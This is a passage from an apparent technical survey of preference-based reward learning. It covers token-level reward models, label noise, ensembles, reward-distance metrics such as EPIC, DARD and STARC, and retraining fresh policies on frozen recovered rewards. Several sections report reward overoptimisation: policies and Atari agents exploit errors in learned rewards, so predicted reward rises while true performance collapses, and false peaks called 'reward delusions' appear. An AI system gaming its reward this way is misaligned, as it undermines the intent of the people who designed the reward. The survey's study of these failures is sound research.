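| 8B | TCRM | 90.4% | 74.3% | 0.23 | 2.22 |
| 14B | Ordinary | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.79 | 5.16 |
| 14B | TC-λ | 92.5% | 86.3% | 0.04 | 1.05 |
| 14B | TCRM | 93.6% | 88.7% | 0.02 | 0.85 |

With ordinary training, the 8B model's scores halfway through a response were barely better than chance at identifying the preferred response. Its score typically changed by about 2.1 from one token to the next. A gap of that size between two complete responses would imply an 89% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred. TCRM reduced the typical change to about 0.5 and left accuracy on full responses almost unchanged. The benefit varied a lot between models. For the 1.7B model, halfway accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 57.6%.

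Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the look-ahead term. In separate tests on Llama 3.1 8B, the smoothness term alone, at its usual weight, cut the mean squared change from 7.98 to 0.05 but raised halfway accuracy only from 53.4% to 61.1%. A smooth curve can therefore contain little more information than a jagged one. The look-ahead term alone left a rougher curve, with a mean squared change of 0.65, but raised accuracy to 77.9%. Using both terms raised it to 84.7%.

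TC-λ comes from Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*, who wanted to classify a text, such as a film review, before reading all of it. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, its prediction now should equal the average of its predictions after the next token. For a text of *T* tokens with outcome *y* (1 or 0), the training target after token *t* is

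$$z_t=\lambda^{T-t}\,y+(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}p_{t+k}$$

where $p_{t+k}$ is the prediction *k* tokens later. If λ is 1, every prediction aims directly at the outcome, and if λ is 0, each one aims at the next prediction. Aiming at later predictions can save data, because it pools information from different texts that pass through similar states.

In Nikulkov's version, the last score replaces the outcome and λ is 0.95. This value of λ may explain why TC-λ did worse than TCRM at the midpoint. Responses in the training data average about 527 tokens, so at the midpoint, roughly 260 tokens from the end, the direct weight on the last score is less than two millionths. TCRM's look-ahead term compares every score directly with the last one. A λ closer to 1 might narrow the difference.

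In one example, a model was asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers and gave 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 13, 21, 34, with a 10 where the 8 should be. The ordinary reward model's scores fluctuate throughout the response, while TCRM's smoother score drops sharply at the 10 and partly recovers as the correct numbers follow. TCRM's score also falls when another response lists the ten numbers correctly but adds an eleventh, and the fall comes at the extra number.

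The scores are still approximate expectations. If they were exact, the current score would not help predict how much the score changes by the end. In Nikulkov's test, higher scores partway through a response tended to rise more by the end, so the earlier scores were not extreme enough.

### Whose preferences did the model learn?

The training data came from a public collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled from several sources (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024). The first version had 81,973 pairs. Another reward model, ArmoRM, chose the preferred response in 59,539 of them, and GPT-4 did so in 8,504. The remaining 13,930 are listed as human-labelled, although the researchers labelled nearly half of these by a fixed rule that preferred refusal for harmful prompts and compliance for harmless ones. Nikulkov used the second version, which leaves out about 5,000 of the ArmoRM pairs because their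 prompts overlapped with a benchmark. In that version, ArmoRM and GPT-4 supplied roughly four-fifths of the preferences.

For each ArmoRM pair, the preferred response had the highest ArmoRM score of five candidates and the rejected one had the lowest. ArmoRM therefore acted as a noiseless simulated labeller, and its score could serve as the true reward for those pairs. But Nikulkov mixes preferences from several labellers and checks only which response wins, so the 90.4% accuracy mostly measures agreement with other models' choices.

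The experiment also cannot show that TCRM recovers a true reward within a response, because the target for every earlier score is the model's own last score. If that score is wrongly higher for long answers, a perfectly trained TCRM will predict the same mistake smoothly from the first token. A direct test would use ArmoRM to label every pair. A language model would then finish each partial response many times, and researchers would compare the TCRM score with ArmoRM's average score for the finished versions.

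A partial check is possible in mathematics, because people can mark the first wrong step in a solution. On ProcessBench, a benchmark of such solutions, a TCRM trained only on whether final answers were right scored 44.9 out of 100 for finding the first error. The best other model trained on the same kind of label scored 43.2, and a much larger model trained with labels for each step scored 78.3. The TCRM trained on the general preference data scored 23.7, so smooth scores don't reliably locate errors.

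Smoother scores didn't make a better language model either. Nikulkov trained one language model with an ordinary reward model and another with a TCRM that also supplied the value estimates that reinforcement learning needs. An AI judge preferred the TCRM-trained model's responses in 33.7% of cases and the other model's in 34.3%. This makes sense if noise at earlier tokens is mostly harmless in ordinary training, which takes its reward from the last score. However, using one unchanged TCRM for both rewards and value estimates cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

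### A large reward model as the truth

Some researchers do have a true reward for complete responses, because they use a large reward model to supply all the labels. They call it the gold reward model and train smaller models to recover its scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) popularized this approach in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They also tried sampled labels but found the results noisier.

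They then used the recovered reward to improve a language model, either by reinforcement learning or by generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest recovered reward (best-of-*n*). The true reward rose at first and then fell, while the recovered reward kept rising. This decline is known as overoptimisation. For best-of-*n*, the change in true reward followed

$$d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

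Here *d* measures how far the chosen responses have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. This β is unrelated to the one that sets label noise. The true reward peaks at *d* = α/(2β). More comparisons and larger reward models raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the true reward at a given distance.

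Ordinary noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the recovered reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting responses with a recovered reward one point higher then raises the true reward by half a point on average, however strong the selection. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to systematic errors in scoring responses unlike the training data, such as a learned preference for long answers that persists after extra length stops helping.

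### Ensembles and wrong labels

People often disagree about which response is better. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 25% of the labels reversed. They trained ensembles of five reward models on the same labels with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the variance.

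The choice can change which response ranks higher. Suppose four models give response A a score of 2 and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give response B a score of 2.5. A has the higher average, at 3 against 2.5, but B has the higher lowest score, at 2.5 against 2. B also ranks higher on the average minus half the variance, which is 1 for A and 2.5 for B.

With correct labels, best-of-*n* selection showed no overoptimisation under any of the three rules. With 25% of labels wrong, only the average overoptimised. Compared with the average single model, ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

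Every network in these ensembles trained on all the wrong labels, whereas in the ensemble that Christiano and colleagues used for robots and games, each network trained on its own random sample of the labels. The cautious rules therefore help only where the networks generalise differently from the same wrong labels, and they don't detect an error that all five networks share.

### When regularisation didn't help

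In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) tested whether stronger regularisation compensates for wrong labels when models summarise posts and answer users. A gold model with 11 billion parameters supplied the true reward, and three simulated labellers made mistakes in different ways. One reversed labels at random, one sampled them by the Bradley-Terry rule, and one added random noise to the gold scores before comparing them.

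All three did similar harm at the same error rate. Up to 30% wrong labels, each additional 10 percentage points lowered the win rate against the original language model by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. With 45% of labels wrong, training still improved the model slightly.

A stronger penalty on moving away from the original model failed to offset the noise and sometimes made results worse. Higher dropout harmed results significantly. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of noise, probably because filtering can remove more of the wrong labels, whereas general regularisation weakens the effect of correct and wrong labels alike. The experiment trained the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, so it doesn't show how these measures affect noise in a recovered reward.

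Wrong labels can shrink the gaps between scores without changing which response scores higher. On otherwise clear pairs, the best-fitting gap falls from 2.2 when 10% of labels are wrong, as with B-Pref's Mistake labeller, to 0.8 when 30% are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found a similar pattern after swapping labels in a set of human preferences. A small model's average gap halved when 16% of labels were swapped, and a larger model's halved at 33%, but accuracy did not change in the same way. Noise also made the small model rely more on length. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped, at which point the labels contain no information about preference.

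Models that learn from graded ratings can also stay accurate despite a lot of noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered average accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84% to 76%. With all labels random, it was 53%.

### More comparisons

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the newest study with a gold model, measures how much additional comparisons help. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters recovered the reward from these labels. The highest true reward that best-of-*n* could reach grew roughly as √log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons. By this rule, going from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons would add about a tenth as much true reward as going from 600 to 300,000.

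The theory treats the problem as picking the best item from a list. If the true rewards of *m* responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best response is on average about σ√(2 log *m*) above the mean. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* responses, or rank about √(2*M*) responses if every pair is compared. The logarithm of √(2*M*) is half the logarithm of 2*M*, so both counts give a gain that grows like √log *M*.

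Aouad and colleagues prove that the same rule holds for sampled labels, because a response's share of wins over many comparisons averages out the noise. Conditions in their experiment were less favourable, since each response appeared in only one pair and sampling reversed 33.6% of the labels. The rule still explained 95% of the variation for the smallest model, compared with 99% with noiseless labels. But with noisy labels, growth in line with log *M* fitted that model's results equally well.

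### New methods for noisy labels

Many tests reverse a fixed share of pairs at random, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) does. Real mistakes are probably more common when two responses are close in quality or good in different ways. Two methods from the same group are meant to account for this. Both use a separate label for each response, such as a like or a rating, instead of comparisons.

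*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents the first, SelectiveRM. It matches labelled responses with the model's predictions for responses of similar meaning. It penalises a match more if the meanings are further apart or the label and the prediction disagree. It has to match only a set share of the data, so it leaves out the labels that fit worst. It can therefore discard a correct label on an unusual response, and users have to guess what share of their labels is correct.

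Pan and colleagues ran an automatic error detector on five popular data sets to show how common the problem is. It flagged between 1.4% and 48% of the labels in each, including 39% in HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons. These figures may overstate the number of mistakes. For HH-RLHF, the detector checked 321,600 labels, about twice the number of comparisons in that data set's training split, which suggests that each comparison was converted into one "good" and one "bad" label. A good response that lost to a better one would then look mislabelled.

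The group's later method, *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), keeps the doubtful labels and corrects for them. It uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how likely each response is to have the wrong label, then adjusts the loss. If "good" and "bad" labels for a response are each wrong 20% of the time, the loss for a "good" label becomes 1.33 times the usual loss for "good" minus 0.33 times the usual loss for "bad". Averaged over right and wrong labels, this equals the loss that the true label would give. The correction becomes unstable when a response's label is highly uncertain, because one label can then have a very large effect. At an error rate of 45%, the two multipliers are 5.5 and 4.5. Both papers report better results than earlier methods for noisy labels.

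Disagreement isn't always error, however. Fang and colleagues use the anchor labels described earlier to predict both an average reward and a spread for each response. If two responses differ by 1 on average, the better one wins 76% of the time when each has a spread of 1, but 59% of the time when each has a spread of 3. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model can represent the extra disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap from about 1.2 to 0.4, as if the responses were closer in quality. On four data sets with split votes, modelling the spread separately gave better reward models, and language models trained on them also improved.

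## Point maze: measuring the distance to the true reward

When a program supplies the labels, researchers can compare the recovered reward directly with the true one. The simplest comparison averages the squared difference between the two over all transitions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* why this can mislead. Scaling and shaping can create large differences that don't matter, and even a tiny difference can be harmful. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 at the goal are almost equal, but an agent should seek the goal under the first and avoid it under the second.

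Training an agent on the recovered reward avoids these problems, but it is slow and can miss errors. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) describe a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a reward model that ranks A above C and C above B. An agent trained on this model correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three. To catch such errors, they measure the distance between the reward functions directly, using Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC).

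### How EPIC works

EPIC first removes shaping from both rewards. It replaces the reward for each transition by

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

where $m(s)$ is the average reward out of *s*, over random actions and random next states, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m$ over random starting states. If the reward contains shaping, every transition out of *s* includes −Φ(*s*). The average reward out of *s* includes it too, so subtracting that average cancels it. Adding γ times the average reward out of *s′* cancels γΦ(*s′*) in the same way. The last term removes the constant that remains.

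Suppose a task has two squares, A and B, and the true reward is 1 for every step that ends on B. The shaped reward below uses a potential of 0 on A and 1 on B, with γ = 0.9.

| Step | True reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after removing shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on A | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| A to B | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Stay on B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Under the shaped reward, the average is −0.05 for steps out of B, 0.95 for steps out of A and 0.45 overall. The result for the step from A to B is 1.9 − 0.045 − 0.95 − 0.405 = 0.5, the same as under the true reward.

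EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two results over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution. Correlation ignores constant shifts and positive scaling. The last step converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are exact opposites. In a simple task where an agent moves along a line, a quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, while training policies on the same rewards took more than four hours.

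Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits the harm from using the wrong reward. Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be optimal policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, and let $G_A$ be the return under $R_A$. Then

$$G_A(\pi_A) - G_A(\pi_B) \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ is the root mean square of $R_A$. The constant *K* expresses a condition on coverage. At any moment, neither policy may be more than *K* times as likely to make a transition as the coverage distribution is to include it. If a policy relies on a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out, no *K* is large enough and the guarantee fails.

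Even with good coverage, the bound is loose. With γ at 0.99 and a distance of 0.069, the bound is 110*K* times the typical size of the true reward. If the true reward never exceeds that size, no two policies' returns can differ by more than 200 times it, so the bound is uninformative once *K* reaches 2. For uniform coverage of a 10 by 10 grid with five actions, *K* could be as high as 50,000. The theorem still guarantees that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

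### Results in the point maze

In the point maze, an agent has to get around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues used several methods to learn rewards for this task from simulated data. For the preference comparisons, they used five-step segments and trained on 5 million steps, enough for about 500,000 pairs. They also penalised the reward network's squared output, but found that the strength of this penalty mainly affected the scale of the rewards.

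The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, measured on transitions from random actions, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. It also gives the average true return over nine runs for agents trained on each reward, both in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, changed maze |
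|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to the true reward of each step | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

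The reward learned from preferences was close to the true reward under all three distributions. In the original maze, agents trained on it did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. In the changed maze they did better, and the learned reward may have been easier to learn from. The AIRL rewards were much further from the true reward, as they seemed to be in Jenner and Gleave's grid plots. The distances above 0.71 mean that the second AIRL reward tended to be high where the true reward was low.

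The researchers designed the Mirage reward to defeat these measurements. It equals the true reward except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The expert almost never goes there, so the distance under expert coverage is practically zero, but an agent trained on this reward fails badly. The problem shows up only in the distance under the mixture's coverage, because the mixture gets past the wall and then wanders.

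Coverage can also exaggerate an error. When the transitions came from a tiny square that excluded the goal, the distance for the reward learned from preferences rose to 0.46, probably because the true reward varies so little in that square that small errors make up much of the variation.

### How much noise a distance represents

A short calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, relates these distances to noise. Suppose the recovered reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the noise survives the removal of shaping unchanged. Let *q* be the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true reward after removing shaping. Then

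$$\rho = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+q}}$$

If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.71 and the distance is 0.38. If the noise has a tenth of the variance, the correlation is 0.95 and the distance is 0.15. The square root in the distance formula makes small amounts of noise look large, so noise with only 1% of the variance still gives a distance of 0.05.

The reverse calculation shows that if all the error in the reward learned from preferences were independent noise, the noise would have a standard deviation between 11% and 20% of the true reward's, depending on the coverage distribution.

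The assumption that noise survives unchanged is nearly correct if every transition has its own independent error, because the errors then nearly cancel in the EPIC formula's averages. An error that depends only on the state the agent leaves becomes one that depends only on the state it enters, multiplied by γ. An error in the form of potential shaping disappears. A neural network's errors are probably a mixture of these kinds, so the percentages above are only a rough guide.

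Errors that cannot show up in any label may produce large distances. In the five-square row, suppose the reward depends on the square the agent enters and the coverage distribution includes each square equally often. The zigzag reward (1, −1, 1, −1, 2) is 0.41 from the true reward, although the agent still does best on the last square. The zigzag (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0), which makes the agent stop one square before the last, has a distance of 0.71, the same as a reward unrelated to the true one.

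The distance doesn't always separate harmless errors from harmful ones so clearly. In the earlier grid example, rewards of 0.08 and 0.1 for staying put would be almost the same distance from the true reward, but only 0.1 would stop the agent from moving.

### Transitions that can't happen

To remove shaping, EPIC averages rewards over pairs of states chosen independently, including pairs that no single step can connect. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues object in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) that a learned reward can have any value on such transitions. For example, a home robot never crosses a room in a single step, so its training data don't show what reward it should get for doing so.

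Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to choose more realistic transitions:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,n(s') - n(s) - \gamma\,k(s,s')$$

Here $n(s)$ is the average reward for steps the agent can take from $s$. The last term uses $k(s,s')$, the average reward for going from a state within one step of $s$ to a state within one step of $s'$. This average can still include pairs of states that no single step connects, but the states in each pair are close together. DARD then computes the correlation and the distance as EPIC does.

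The researchers tested both distances in Reacher and in Bouncing Balls, where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls. The table shows distances under random actions and the true returns of trained agents.

| Reward | Balls, EPIC | Balls, DARD | Balls, return | Reacher, EPIC | Reacher, DARD | Reacher, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
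| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible transitions | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted to the shaped reward of each step | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Fitted to preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

EPIC gives a large distance to a reward that is wrong only on impossible transitions. In Reacher, it also puts the reward learned from preferences closer to the true reward than the one fitted to each step, although the agent trained on the preference-based reward did far worse. DARD ranks the two correctly, but the small gap between its distances, 0.050 and 0.064, does not reflect how badly that agent failed.

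DARD works less well for jagged rewards when the true reward changes little from one step to the next, because subtracting the average of nearby transitions removes most of the true variation but leaves the noise. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 across the whole maze but only 0.1 among neighbouring transitions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. By the calculation above, EPIC would give a distance of about 0.05 and DARD about 0.38.

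Wulfe and colleagues found this pattern in the point maze. For a reward fitted to the true reward of each step, the distance to the true reward under random actions was 0.015 with EPIC and 0.195 with DARD. When they made each time step five times as long, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the distances fell to 0.006 with EPIC and 0.016 with DARD.

### Stronger guarantees and missing data

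A small EPIC distance doesn't always mean that two rewards favour similar behaviour. Two rewards could assign the same enormous values to impossible jumps but differ on every step the agent can take. If the coverage distribution includes those jumps, the correlation is close to 1 and the distance is small. Skalse and colleagues prove that no fixed multiple of the EPIC distance limits the loss as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

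They propose a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) that does provide such a limit. One member replaces each reward by

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{S'}$ is an average over next states *S′*, drawn with the environment's real transition probabilities, and $V^\pi$ is the expected return under some fixed policy π. This is the advantage of action *a* under that policy, so here too an advantage function stands in for the reward. The method then scales both results to the same size and measures how far apart they are. The STARC distance sets both an upper and a lower limit on the worst-case loss, up to constant factors, and is zero only if the two rewards rank all policies identically.

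In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation with actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for this version of STARC. STARC was much less accurate in Reacher, where it had to be estimated from samples. A shaped copy of the true reward should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. Sampling errors add to the distance instead of cancelling out. The estimates still ranked four test rewards correctly, but they would be poor at measuring a small amount of noise.

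A different problem arises when researchers have reward values only for recorded transitions and can't query the reward elsewhere. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show how this affects EPIC in an example with eight states. They shaped a constant reward with 1,000 random potentials and applied EPIC's formula to one transition each time. The result was always the same when every transition was recorded. Its standard deviation was 2.8 with about a third of the transitions missing and 7.4 with 77% missing. The usual approximation divides by the number of transitions there would be if none were missing, so gaps in the data distort the averages and some of the shaping remains.

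Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages over the states that follow one another in the data, then adds four more averages to cancel the leftover potentials. They prove that SRRD's worst-case shaping error, relative to the size of the reward, is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's. The proof assumes that nearly all the transitions that follow the data's normal course are present. In two simulated tasks on 20 by 20 grids, SRRD needed fewer transitions than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies of a reward. But these copies contained no noise, and the researchers leave random errors to future work.

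### Comparing the order of trajectories

All these distances require a second reward to compare with. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a measure that needs only preferences between trajectories. If *P* is the number of pairs that the reward and the labeller rank the same way, and *Q* the number they rank in opposite ways, the coefficient is

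$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

where $X_0$ counts pairs that tie only under the reward and $Y_0$ pairs that tie only for the labeller. With eight agreements, two disagreements and no ties, it is 0.6. A score of 1 means complete agreement and −1 complete disagreement.

The coefficient does not measure how a trajectory's total reward is divided among its steps. Both zigzag rewards in the five-square row have a coefficient of 1 on undiscounted two-square segments, despite EPIC distances of 0.41 and 0.71.

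The coefficient can still help people design rewards. In one study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander to match an expert's preferences. All of them saw the total rewards for each pair of trajectories, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six practitioners' rewards landed on the target in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were small, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points.

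The coefficient changes in sudden steps as pairs switch order, so gradient descent can't optimise it directly. The trainable version, Soft-TAC, replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth curve:

$$\text{loss} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[y\,\tanh\left(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1)-G(\tau_2)]\right)\right]$$

Here *y* is 1 if the labeller prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 otherwise, *G* is the recovered return, and α controls how sharply the curve rises. Labels that strongly contradict the model have little effect on training with Soft-TAC. If the model scores the trajectory the labeller rejected 5 higher than the preferred one, the gradient on that gap has magnitude 0.99 under cross-entropy but 0.0002 under Soft-TAC with α = 1. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can also leave a confident mistake by the model uncorrected.

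Muslimani and colleagues prove that as α grows without limit, wrong labels don't change the best reward if each pair's label is right more than half the time and some available reward fits all the correct labels. In this limit, only the order of the totals matters, so the guarantee covers any reward that ranks the trajectories correctly, however jagged it is.

Soft-TAC did as well as cross-entropy or better. With human labels, Soft-TAC's average return was −23 in Reacher and 1,011 in Hopper, compared with −31 and 991 for cross-entropy, though neither difference was statistically significant. Agents trained on the environments' own rewards did far better, with returns of −3 in Reacher and 2,540 in Hopper.

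The clearest gain came from simulated labels in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For each pair of recorded drives, a program labeled the one with the shorter lap time as preferred, and the reward model learned a single weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy produced a weight of 0.5, because the pairs that the model ranked wrongly counteracted the rest. Those pairs had little effect on Soft-TAC, which produced a weight of 7.0. The resulting agents averaged 271 seconds per lap, compared with 278 for cross-entropy and 276 for the game's default reward.

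## Half-cheetah and a two-room grid: retraining on the recovered reward

Many of the returns quoted so far for robots and Atari games were earned by the policy that learned alongside the reward model. That policy can do well even if it could not have learned the task from the final recovered reward alone. A stricter test is to freeze the recovered reward, train a new policy on it from random initial weights, and score the new policy by the true reward. McKinney and colleagues call the first policy the sampler, because it supplies the segments for labelling, and the new one the relearner.

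Someone who only needs the sampler, in the environment where it learned, can ignore the difference. But anyone who later wants to train a larger network or use a better algorithm needs a reward that works without the sampler. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method whose rewards can't do this learns policies from preferences and shouldn't count as reward learning.

### Why the first policy can succeed and a fresh one fail

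The sampler learns from a series of rewards, and each round of labels can correct errors that its current behaviour exposes. Suppose the recovered reward is too high when a robot slides on its back. If the sampler starts sliding, the labeller marks those segments as worse, and the next version of the reward is lower there. If the sampler never slides, the error remains but does no harm. A fresh policy explores in a different order and may discover sliding after the labelling has stopped.

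Two kinds of error in a recovered reward can cause a new policy trained on it to fail. At a false peak, the reward is higher than anywhere the sampler went, so even a perfect optimiser would go there. With a misleading slope, the reward is highest in the right place but steers an untrained policy away from it. The sampler did its early learning on an earlier version of the reward, so it never had to learn from scratch on the final one. Finn and colleagues' almond-pouring robot may have had one of these problems, since policies trained on its finished cost function succeeded much less often than the policy trained while the cost was being learned.

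### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues ran an early version of the test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their agents learned nine games from expert demonstrations and up to 6,800 labels from a simulated labeller, each comparing two clips of about 1.7 seconds. For each game, the researchers froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps.

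The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the usual way, even though a finished reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed. This suggests that the predicted reward had false peaks. The published curves show only one run per game.

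An earlier check had not revealed the problem in Montezuma's Revenge. Ibarz and colleagues had compared total recovered reward with total true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps, and with simulated labels the two agreed reasonably well. However, those stretches came from an agent that had learned alongside the reward model, so the comparison couldn't reveal errors in places that this agent avoided.

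When labelling continued during training, agents still sometimes exploited errors, especially if the labels were noisy. The score dropped while the predicted reward rose, until new labels marked the exploit as bad and the score recovered. The researchers found lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards.

### Longer training between label rounds in half-cheetah

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes these failures worse. In half-cheetah, the true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for force. A single network learned it from 2,000 sampled labels on pairs of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers varied only how long the sampler trained between rounds, from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round (1 million to 8 million in total). For each training length, they produced ten reward models and trained five fresh policies on each, using the sampler's algorithm and settings.

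A larger budget raised the sampler's true return but lowered the true return of the fresh policies. Anyone who chose the budget by the sampler's return would therefore have picked the reward that produced the worst fresh policies.

The researchers attribute this to the larger budget narrowing the range of behaviour in the labelled segments. In an example data set from the 8-million-step budget, most segments had a high true reward, because the sampler soon learned to run well. In an example from the 1-million-step budget, the segments were spread more evenly from poor to good. A reward model trained on the narrower set may fit good running closely but learn little about how to improve on poor running.

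For example, suppose every labelled segment shows a speed between 8 and 10. A reward that rises with speed over this range fits all the labels, whatever it does below 8. If it falls as speed rises from 0 to 4, a policy that starts out barely moving gets more reward for staying still than for speeding up slightly.

This explanation is plausible but untested. No experiment varied the spread of the segments while keeping the budget fixed, which would only require mixing some early, clumsy segments into the 8-million-step data. Wrong labels are probably not the cause, because over 50 steps even a small difference per step produces the right label almost every time. The curves show only true returns, so they don't show whether the fresh policies met misleading slopes or false peaks. The true reward is very simple, which makes the failure more striking. McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear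 whether the same cause explains the failures in Atari.

The effect did not appear in a single-room 10 by 10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. Fresh policies did slightly better than their samplers, and a larger budget didn't make them fail noticeably more often. The EPIC distance from the true reward started to grow after 400,000 steps, but this didn't noticeably lower the returns. The researchers suggest that in such a small grid the sampler either finds the best policy for the recovered reward, so a fresh policy does equally well, or explores so little that reward learning fails completely.

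How they obtained the fresh policies may also have mattered. In the grids, they calculated a near-optimal policy directly from the recovered reward, without trial and error. This calculation can't get stuck on a misleading slope, so only errors that change which behaviour is best, such as false peaks, could harm the resulting policy.

### False peaks in the two-room grid

McKinney and colleagues found false peaks in a different grid, which measures 20 by 20 squares. A wall with a gap two squares wide separates an inside room from an outside room, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. True rewards range from −1 to 10. The reward model learned from 2,500 sampled labels on 30-step segments, a tenth of them from random behaviour at the start. The sampler usually stayed inside, so the labels covered much of the outside room poorly.

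The network's design barely constrained the reward for squares that never appeared in a labelled segment. Its input had one entry per square, set to 1 for the agent's square and 0 for the rest, so it contained no information about which squares were neighbours. Training doesn't change the weights on an unseen square's entry, which keep their random initial values, but it does change the later layers, which all squares share. Fitting other squares therefore shifts the rewards for unseen squares too, and when there are many unseen squares, a few are likely to end up with very high rewards. McKinney and colleagues call these false peaks "reward delusions".

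An agent gains from moving to a false peak only if the peak is high enough to make up for the reward lost on the way. With the discount factor used, 0.99, an agent that can get 10 per step by staying put gains from crossing 20 unrewarded squares only if the peak gives more than about 12.2 per step.

The researchers compared single networks with ensembles of five, built as in the 2017 method, using 20 random seeds. With ensembles, every fresh policy did at least as well as its sampler. With single networks, some fresh policies did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. The samplers did about equally well with both, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit of ensembles.

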